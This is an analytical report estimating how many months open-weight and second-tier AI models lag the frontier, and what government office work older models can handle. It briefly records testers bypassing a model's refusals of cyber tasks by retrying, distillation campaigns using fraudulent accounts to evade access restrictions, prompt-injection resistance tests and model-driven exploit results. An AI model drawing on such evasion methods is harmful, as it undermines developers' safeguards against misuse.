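An average lag hides large differences between kinds of work. CAISI published these scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and two frontier models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (advanced school mathematics) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
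| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 is 38 points behind Mythos Preview on PortBench but only 1.5 points behind on GPQA Diamond, a gap within the margin of error. An agency that was refused Mythos Preview and used GLM-5.2 instead would barely notice the difference when asking science questions, but would notice it at once when converting old software.

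The mathematics tests can't measure lag because all three models get nearly everything right. A supplier ten months behind could score as well on them as one two months behind. If an index contains many such tests, the differences between models' scores come mostly from the few tests that are still hard.

CAISI's own method helps to explain why the gap depends on difficulty. The method comes from the scoring of school exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates the chance that the model succeeds as

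p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI converts ability into points, and 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. In its May evaluation, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good on any task. The effect on success rates depends on how hard the task is:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate | GPT-5.5's success rate | Difference |
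|---|---|---|
| 95% (an easy task) | 99.6% | 5 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 5% (a hard task) | 43% | 38 points |

The right-hand columns follow from the formula. They show why people who use AI for easy work and people who use it for hard work can disagree strongly about whether the Chinese models have caught up without either group being wrong.

But difficulty can't fully explain why the gap between the two models is smaller on GPQA Diamond than on PortBench. Treating the share of test cases passed as a success rate, Mythos Preview's odds of success on PortBench are between five and six times GLM-5.2's. If the same ratio applied to GPQA Diamond, Mythos Preview would get over 98% of the questions right, but it gets 93%. Perhaps some of the remaining science questions are faulty, so that no model can do much better. Or perhaps GLM-5.2 is closer to the frontier in science than in programming,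 in which case a single ability score misdescribes it.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has a similarly uneven record. In the May evaluation, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, then two to three months old, on all five science and mathematics tests. It was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a set of hacking challenges, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's eight-month figure averages the two groups of results and describes neither group very well. A government should look instead at the lag on tasks like its own.

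### Have developers trained for the tests?

Unlike the other tests in the first table, PortBench is both hard and unpublished. Once a test's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can keep adjusting its model until the score improves. Epoch thinks this is a plausible reason open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests.

The two software tests fit that suspicion. GLM-5.2 is only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, but 36 points behind on PortBench. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished test.

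This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Opus 4.8 also does much worse on PortBench, falling from 87% on the public test to 61%. That leaves it 17 points behind GPT-5.5, almost as far as GLM-5.2 is behind Opus 4.8. Either Anthropic has the same problem, or PortBench tests something that OpenAI's model is good at. It would take several more held-out tests to conclude that Z.ai had trained for the public ones.

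A test on an unusual subject helps somewhat in measuring the gap, because few developers would think of training for it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes one in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by about seven months, which is longer than Epoch's general average and close to CAISI's figures.

### Objections to the longer estimates

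DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro would put it level with models only about two months old, but according to Transformer, the company described V4 as three to six months behind the leading models. The upper end of that range is only two months short of CAISI's estimate, so DeepSeek and the US government disagree less than their choices of benchmark suggest.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that its chart of a widening gap conflicts with the Artificial Analysis index, which shows a roughly constant gap. This dispute is mainly about whether the gap is growing, and a constant gap could still be eight months wide.

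In CAISI's defence, it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results. It has also produced figures favourable to Chinese models. It estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, against Epoch's estimate of six to seven, which suggests that CAISI doesn't habitually exaggerate the gap.

A list of tests fixed in advance can still favour one side. CAISI gave each of its five fields equal weight. The only abstract reasoning test it reported in May was ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 included no test of abstract reasoning. So when CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six, part of the change may have come from leaving out a field in which Chinese models had done badly.

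It's hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell. Raschka's figures for the lag at release, which go back to 2024, show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Tests may also understate what open models can do. AISI concedes that it probably underestimates them slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. To guard against this, CAISI ran the models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommended, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that nothing was broken. It also used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10% lower. But it gave every model the same simple software for using tools,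 which an agency with good engineers could adapt to its own model.

The agency could also let the model work for longer. The Decoder reported that in Lyptus's cyber tests, GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks when it could read and write two million tokens (fragments of words), and 10.5-hour tasks when it could use ten million. Lyptus found that the length of tasks models could manage had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, using five times as many tokens gave the same gain as about ten months of progress, which is more than any lag in the table.

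A government with a cheap open-weight model might therefore close much of the gap by spending more on each task. That assumes the weaker model uses the extra budget as well as the frontier model would, which is doubtful because GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first third of AISI's simulated network attack and then got stuck. The frontier model's owner can also spend more, so extra spending helps more on threshold tasks than on contest tasks.

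The objections are reasons to shorten the longest estimates somewhat, and the evidence from held-out tests and withheld models is a reason to lengthen the shortest. A fair guess for L in the previous section's method is about three months for routine questions and problems like those in public tests, and six to eight months for long or unfamiliar technical work.

### Which of these suppliers could a government accept?

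Most of the lags given so far are for Chinese models. A government willing to run Chinese weights on its own machines can get them, and the models' refusals are unlikely to stop it. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

Other governments will have doubts about the content of Chinese models' answers. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. That would worry an intelligence agency using the model to read Chinese newspapers, but it might not matter to an agency using it to write software. An agency that connects a model to its email and files also needs one that outsiders can't take over with hidden instructions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted such attacks for longer than other open-weight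 models, but not for as long as the American closed models.

A government that rules out Chinese models has worse options. The table shows how far behind several suppliers' models were on the day of release. The first two lags come from Raschka. The others come from applying the same rule to the index scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025 and updated in May 2026. The rule counts a model's lag from the first closed model to score at least as high.

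| Model | Developer | Weights | Released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | open | November 2026 | 2 months |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | open | December 2026 | almost 6 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | open | August 2025 | at least 6 months |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | open | April 2025 | about 7 months |
| Muse Spark | Meta (US) | closed | April 2026 | about 2 months |
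| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | closed | July 2025 | 0 to 1 month |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral (France) | closed | May 2025 | about 8 months |

The calculated lags are rough, because a difference of a point or two on Epoch's index can change a model's lag by months. Muse Spark, for example, scored only 0.2 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier.

On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring American open-weight model was Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier. A closed model had first reached Ergo's score 177 days before. The best Chinese model was 93 days behind on the same day, so the US government would roughly double its lag by insisting on an American open-weight model. If the doubling time is four months, the conversion in the previous section implies that an agency using the Chinese model could handle tasks about 59% as long as the frontier's, and one using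 Ergo could handle tasks about 37% as long.

That choice also depends on very few companies. Until Ergo appeared, an agency that insisted on American weights had to accept something no better. Meta was once a stronger source. Its Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024, but Llama 4 Maverick was about seven months behind the following spring. In 2026 Meta released a much better model, Muse Spark, but kept its weights closed. If Meta joined a refusal, the government would lose access to Muse Spark and keep only the Llama models, which would by then be far out of date.

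A downloaded model falls further behind the frontier as it ages. OpenAI's gpt-oss was at least six months behind when it came out, and an agency still relying on it in December 2026 would have been at least 22 months behind. In CAISI's tests, it scored lower than the newer Kimi K2 Thinking on seven of eight benchmarks. Yet people downloaded gpt-oss more than twenty times as often in the month after its release as they downloaded Kimi in the month after Kimi's release, so many users evidently cared about something other than the highest score. Size may be part of the reason. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, while the Kimi K2 series has about a trillion and needs far more expensive hardware.

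An agency with little hardware can run only small models, so their lag is the one that matters. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. A police force with a few good desktop computers could therefore be up to a year behind the frontier, even if its country's intelligence service was running the largest open models and was only a few months behind.

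Closed models from other companies can be closer to the frontier than any American open-weight model. xAI matters most here because it had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. On Epoch's scores from May 2026, Grok 4 matched the best models available when it was released in July 2025. On Epoch's earlier scores, it was about a month behind. Its predecessor, Grok 3, had been at least two months behind. So xAI had reached the frontier at least once before the dispute, and it may not belong among the second-tier developers.

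OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month of Grok 4's release. If the military had received Grok 4 in February 2026, it would have had a model that was overtaken six months earlier. By then Claude Opus 4.6 was 8 points ahead of Grok 4 on Epoch's index, which equals the average gap between the frontier and the best open-weight models in the first months of that year. Whether Emil Michael was right to describe Grok as a frontier alternative therefore depends on which version xAI installed.

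A European government that wanted a European supplier would have had to wait longer. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 scored slightly below models that OpenAI had released the previous September. Mistral may have gained or lost ground since. If it still trails by eight months, a French ministry could shorten its lag considerably by running a Chinese or American open-weight model on its own computers, as long as it was willing to depend on foreign developers for the next version.

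## Why do slower developers catch up within months, and could that change?

Slower developers catch up mainly because the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls every year. They also copy the leaders' methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. The lag could still grow, and for Chinese developers it probably will in 2027, because the US government is restricting their access to advanced chips and American developers are getting better at keeping Chinese developers from using their models.

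Slower developers are much closer to the frontier than their spending alone would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

### Training gets cheaper

Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. This gives a rough idea of how long a poorer developer should take to match a richer one. Let k be the compute the leader used divided by the compute the follower has. If the requirement falls by a factor a each year, and the follower's compute grows by a factor g each year, then

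lag in years = ln k / ln(a × g)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no growth would need about 15 months. It would need ten months if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute gap to close | Lag if the follower's compute is flat | Lag if it grows 2.5 times a year |
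|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 10 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| 6 times | 3 times (distillation makes up the rest) | 7 months | 5 months |
| 60 times | 10 times | 7 months | 6 months |

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, so the top row is too pessimistic. Either followers have some other help, or the sixfold estimate is too low for them. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for the much higher rate in the bottom row. That rate covers everything that reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, so it presumably includes distillation, which shouldn't be counted again.

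The formula is crude because it leaves out the time a follower spends working out a new method and counts a company's whole budget as spending on one model.

### Copying methods and hiring people

A developer that knows something is possible can often work out how to do it. Academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, though few details were public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors released their own within months.

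Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each new era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, roughly half as long as they had taken to match GPT-3.5 Turbo in the previous era. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The trend covers only three eras, and the last figure would be six months if measured from GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

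Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders keep improving. The leaders can also copy their followers, particularly those that publish their work. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy the leaders' results.

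Staff who change jobs also carry knowledge between developers, both from leaders to followers and from followers to leaders. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid most employers. Their junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Nobody seems to have estimated by how many months such moves shorten the lag.

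### Running models gets cheaper too

Cheaper training leads to more suppliers, but a government that hosts a model itself also has to pay to run it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models running on a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, were at most a year behind the frontier. Longterm Wiki breaks this down into lags of six or seven months on three sets of test scores and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Part of the improvement came from the card, which can hold models of about 40 billion parameters, up from 28 billion on the previous generation.

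In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed no newer version of this finding, so it is a weak guide to the present. Epoch also warned when it published the finding that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be longer.

### What distillation adds

To distil a model, developers ask it many questions, keep the good answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. In the original, stricter sense, they train their model on the probabilities that the other model assigns to every possible next word, but outsiders don't normally see these.

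It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model with about 800,000 examples. These are the scores, in per cent, that Epoch AI reports:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
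| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

A distilled model keeps most of its teacher's ability if it is somewhat smaller than the teacher, but loses most of it if it is much smaller. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation can substitute for several times as much compute, though probably not ten times. Distillation is also not enough by itself, because models learn much of their reasoning through trial and error, and a follower still has to run that training itself.

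### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Just Security reported that in the same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

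In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Shen (2026) collected the replies in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Others objected that US officials had produced no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

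Xian's point makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from the ground up on Fable's answers, but Moonshot could have added some of those answers late in training. Anthropic had seen MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

K3's own answers provide some evidence. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of responses. But K3 could also have picked up the name from the large amount of text by Claude on the internet.

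Three US security agencies extended the accusation to six developers in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the developers' strategy. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, more than six months after R1, so DeepSeek could only have used them for later versions.

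Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common practice. Distillation is indeed common. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese documents, including published papers whose authors say openly that they trained Qwen models on OpenAI's answers.

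Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Epoch's estimate of a several-fold saving is compatible with either view, because the saving is large but still leaves the follower with a lot of work.

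### What if the leaders blocked distillation?

Based on the figures in the first table, a follower that is five to seven months behind with distillation would be 10 to 15 months behind without it.

Blocking distillation had had some effect by November 2026. A source told Reuters that Z.ai missed its date for GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had improved (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The company instead released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. (Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance.) So with blocking, as with refusal, a single leading company that fails to join in can undo much of the others' effort.

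Cyber test results hint at how well a model performs when its developer can't distil the relevant skill. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but scored 32% on a test of exploiting browser flaws, where the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's safeguards kept such material out of the answers Moonshot could collect. If so, losing distillation may set a developer back by months rather than years, since AISI still put open models only four to seven months behind on cyber. But this is weak evidence, because Moonshot could distil ordinary programming skill, which also helps with hacking.

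A government is likely to face a longer lag if the leaders' safeguards block the capability it wants. But sorting messages and summarising files look like ordinary office work, so a follower can distil those skills from the leaders' models even if the government wants them for a purpose the leaders would refuse.

### What else could lengthen the lag?

Chips matter most for large new models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies more compute than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Moonshot rents most of its compute abroad. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that losing that access entirely could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to 12 or more. A supplier's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases yearly,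 so the slower schedule alone would add three months to the typical lag.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects the gap to widen in the near term. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire argues that closing every loophole would give the United States a lead of years. Closing them all would require much better enforcement than there has been. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with smugglers moving over $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Chinese developers may also manage with Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

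None of this holds back an American second-tier developer. Export controls could thus leave Washington's own substitutes untouched while making everybody else's worse.

The leaders could also restrict their best models to internal use or chosen customers, which would leave followers nothing new to distil. Open-weight developers can also withhold or delay their models. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best closed, and Moonshot promised to release K3's weights 11 days after launch. Developers have a growing reason to wait longer. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. If Z.ai or Beijing decided that such a model was too dangerous to publish, governments that rely on downloads would have to use its predecessor.

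AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than all of these. The leaders can run more copies of better models on their own research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the company's public prices, has been doubling about monthly. In April, it judged the research gains noticeable but not yet game-changing. Suppose the leaders made two years' progress in one year while a follower six months behind kept its old pace. At the end of that year, the follower would need another 18 months to match what the leaders already had. In practice, it would speed up somewhat, since followers also use coding agents.

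### What could shorten it?

If the leading developers all stopped training for three months, a follower that kept training could cut its lag by up to three months. It would gain less if it relied on distillation, because the leaders would produce no better models for it to learn from during the pause. If the leaders paused only their releases, only the visible gap would narrow, because their research would continue.

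Diminishing returns would help followers for longer. Something similar happened in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI concentrated on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster. By December 2024 the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had practically caught up with GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose for that era. By then, however, OpenAI had already reopened the gap with o1, a new kind of model.

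State funding can help a follower catch up by narrowing the compute gap. By the formula above, doubling a follower's compute from a tenth of the leader's to a fifth would shorten its lag by three to five months. A government that fears refusal could fund a domestic open-weight developer as insurance, though money helps little if the developer can't buy the chips. China already encourages distillation for use in its factories, and McGuire thinks subsidies probably explain part of DeepSeek's low prices.

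### What a government needs to run a lagging model

Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone would take 18 of them, and running the model would take more memory. The weights of GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, would need five. An intelligence service can afford that. Serving very many users at once is harder, and Moonshot suspended new sign-ups days after K3's launch because it ran out of capacity.

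Some governments may have trouble getting chips. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. A government there could rent access to open models from a hosting company such as Fireworks, but that company could also refuse to serve it.

The government also needs engineers to keep the model running and build the software around it, often called a harness, that feeds it documents, lets it use other programs and checks its work. The harness makes a large difference. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around its model. An agency that downloads K3 has to find or build equivalent tools.

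Good engineers can also improve a model after its release. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much progress now comes from training existing models further and giving them more time on each task.

More compute per task partly closes the gap. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American model succeeded in six or seven. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, ten attempts would give it a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the American model. But a real defender might notice the failed attempts. On the test of browser flaws, K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did in 20, so there is no sign that more attempts would have helped it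 there.

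## Which office work can governments do with older models?

A model a year or more behind the frontier can do most of the office work that governments now give to language models. Several agencies have used models that old to draft, summarise, translate and sort text. The case for using older models is weaker for longer tasks, such as writing a report that takes a professional a whole day, because checking the model's attempt can take more time than the model saves.

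### The State Department's older chatbot

StateChat is the US State Department's internal chatbot, which staff use mainly to summarise, draft and translate documents. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 until President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. Three days after the order, the department was moving it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which it told staff StateChat would use "for now", according to The Straits Times' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic*. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 nearly 11 months earlier, in April 2025, and had been selling its successor, GPT-5, since August.

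StateChat lost more than a year of built-in knowledge when the State Department replaced Claude with GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reported that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, while Claude's ran to June 2025. Without other sources, GPT-4.1 would have no information about who won the US election of November 2024 or the fall of the Syrian government a month later. That is a nuisance for a diplomat who asks about current events, but not for one who wants a summary of a pasted cable. Staff who had built custom chatbots on Claude also had to move them to another company's model by 6 March.

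The words "for now" suggest that the department meant to upgrade. It may have done so, but it doesn't seem to have publicly named a newer model. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* mentions an "upgraded tool" but doesn't name the model. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, which described StateChat in October, doesn't name one either.

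The switch shows that the department could tolerate an older model. Agencies had six months to phase out Claude, and officials would hardly have moved so fast if they had expected GPT-4.1 to make the chatbot useless. But they were also obeying a presidential order, and may have cared more about obeying it promptly than about quality. They probably chose GPT-4.1 because it was ready to use. A source in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* said that the department had based StateChat on several models and that the ban vindicated this approach.

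Nobody appears to have compared the work staff did before and after the switch. StateChat had about 58,000 users in mid-April, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026), and more than 62,000 by June. So the switch to the older model didn't make large numbers of people stop using it, though staff who handle sensitive documents can't simply use a public chatbot instead.

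In the department's own survey, 90% of regular users said StateChat saved them time, but they answered months before the switch. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) dates the survey to August and September 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 only at the end of that September, so nearly all the respondents must have been judging an earlier model. Regular users had also presumably kept using the chatbot because they found it helpful. Those who saved no time complained mainly about poor answers and checking that took longer than doing the task by hand, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026).

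### Other agencies' models

US agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' 2025 inventories and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. Many of the publicly known uses affected by the ban were meant to save staff time. The Office of Personnel Management was trying Claude for summarising, drafting and "decision support", and the International Trade Administration wanted it to produce analytical reports. The Department of Veterans Affairs used it to help review possible security incidents.

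Few entries include the version of the model an agency runs, but NASA listed Claude Sonnet 3.5 for two chatbots. One helps staff edit documents and understand code, and the other was planned for handling sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic released that model in June 2024 and an improved version in October 2024, so if the entries were up to date, NASA was relying on a model 16 to 20 months old when the ban came.

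In March 2025 the General Services Administration gave about 1,500 staff a chatbot for drafting emails and other general tasks. It ran on newer models: Claude Haiku 3.5, an updated Sonnet 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, all about five months old. One employee said it was about as good as an intern, according to Fortune (2025).

The inventories leave out national security uses and the Department of Defense, so they cover the less sensitive part of government, and they are incomplete even there. The Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude, although about 100 of the department's engineers were writing software with it. A spokesman said those engineers had switched easily to alternatives, but the alternatives included OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, so their experience is weak evidence about older models.

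A better model would resolve only some staff complaints about these tools. When the General Services Administration surveyed its employees in May 2025, a third cited inaccurate content as a reason they didn't use its chatbot more, and a third cited poor output, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences. But 52% complained that the chatbot wasn't built into the way they already worked. The first version of StateChat, the State Department's chatbot, kept a single conversation for 24 hours and took hours to process an uploaded document. Its testers wanted easier uploads and connections to the department's own data, according to the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026). An agency with good engineers can add such features to a chatbot whether its model is old or new.

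### Sorting emails with Llama 2

The simplest job in these examples used the oldest model. In January 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees deferred resignation in an email titled "Fork in the Road". Staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), working inside the Office of Personnel Management, classified the replies with Llama 2, which Meta had released 18 months earlier, in July 2023, according to a Wired story quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*.

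DOGE ran Meta's model locally and sent no data over the internet, according to Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*. Musk owned the company that makes Grok, but his staff used a rival's old model, which they could run themselves and Meta couldn't withdraw.

The task was fairly easy, because employees could accept the offer by replying with the word "resign", and a plain text search would have found many of the acceptances. No public figure exists for how often Llama 2 misread the rest. The case shows that officials were content to use an 18-month-old model, but it doesn't establish how accurate the model was.

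DOGE also used older models for work that needed much more judgment. President Trump ordered a review of every Department of Veterans Affairs contract within 30 days, and DOGE used an AI tool to help. ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to experts in AI and government procurement, who found that it relied on older general-purpose models unsuited to the task. "I'm sure mistakes were made," said Sahil Lavingia, who worked at DOGE at the time.

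### How old a model could do a professional's work?

The best evidence on harder office work comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a test developed at OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

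The main results come from 220 of these tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a human and said which they preferred. The table adds each model's release date. Its last column shows how fast a professional works with the model's help, where 1 is the speed of working alone.

| Model | Released | Share of comparisons the model won | Professional's speed with the model |
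|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 29.1% | 1.02 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% | 1.12 |

The speeds assume that the professional checks the model's attempt and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The average time is then

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time for checking, H the time for doing the task by hand and w the share of comparisons the model wins. Checking took 109 minutes on average and the task itself 404. The model takes only a few minutes, so it saves time if it wins more than about 27% of comparisons. GPT-4o fell well short of that and would have made the average task an hour longer. A professional who kept asking GPT-4o for new attempts until one was good enough would have taken more than twice as long as without it.

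This could explain why some StateChat users lost time on checking. GPT-4.1 wasn't in the test, but it probably falls between GPT-4o and o3, close to the point where a model stops being worth using for day-long tasks. The trade-off is much better for a short email, since the employee can read a draft in a minute. Summaries are harder to check thoroughly, because the employee has to read the original.

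No model had reached parity, meaning that it did at least as well as the professional half the time. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, came closest, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. (The table counts only wins.) OpenAI's models had gained 26.5 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, or about 1.8 points a month, and Patwardhan and colleagues describe the progress as roughly linear. At that pace, Anthropic would have reached parity in about October 2025, and OpenAI's models would have won half of all comparisons outright by about February 2026.

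We can put these dates into the earlier formula for a threshold task, where the acceptable lag is the time since a frontier model first met the standard.

| Standard | When a model first met it | Acceptable lag in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting short email replies, as DOGE did | July 2023 or earlier | at least 41 months |
| Running a chatbot like StateChat | April 2025 or earlier | at least 20 months |
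| Saving time on day-long tasks, with full checking | about April 2025 | about 20 months |
| Matching a professional half the time | October 2025 to February 2026 (extrapolated) | 10 to 14 months |

In the first two rows, models count as good enough because agencies used them, though a stricter agency might disagree. But every figure in the right-hand column is longer than the three to eight months by which the leading open-weight models trail the frontier, so a ministry limited to those models in December 2026 could probably still do all four kinds of work. A ministry limited to small models that fit on a desktop computer, which may be a year behind, could do the first three but might not manage the fourth.

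### What the test leaves out

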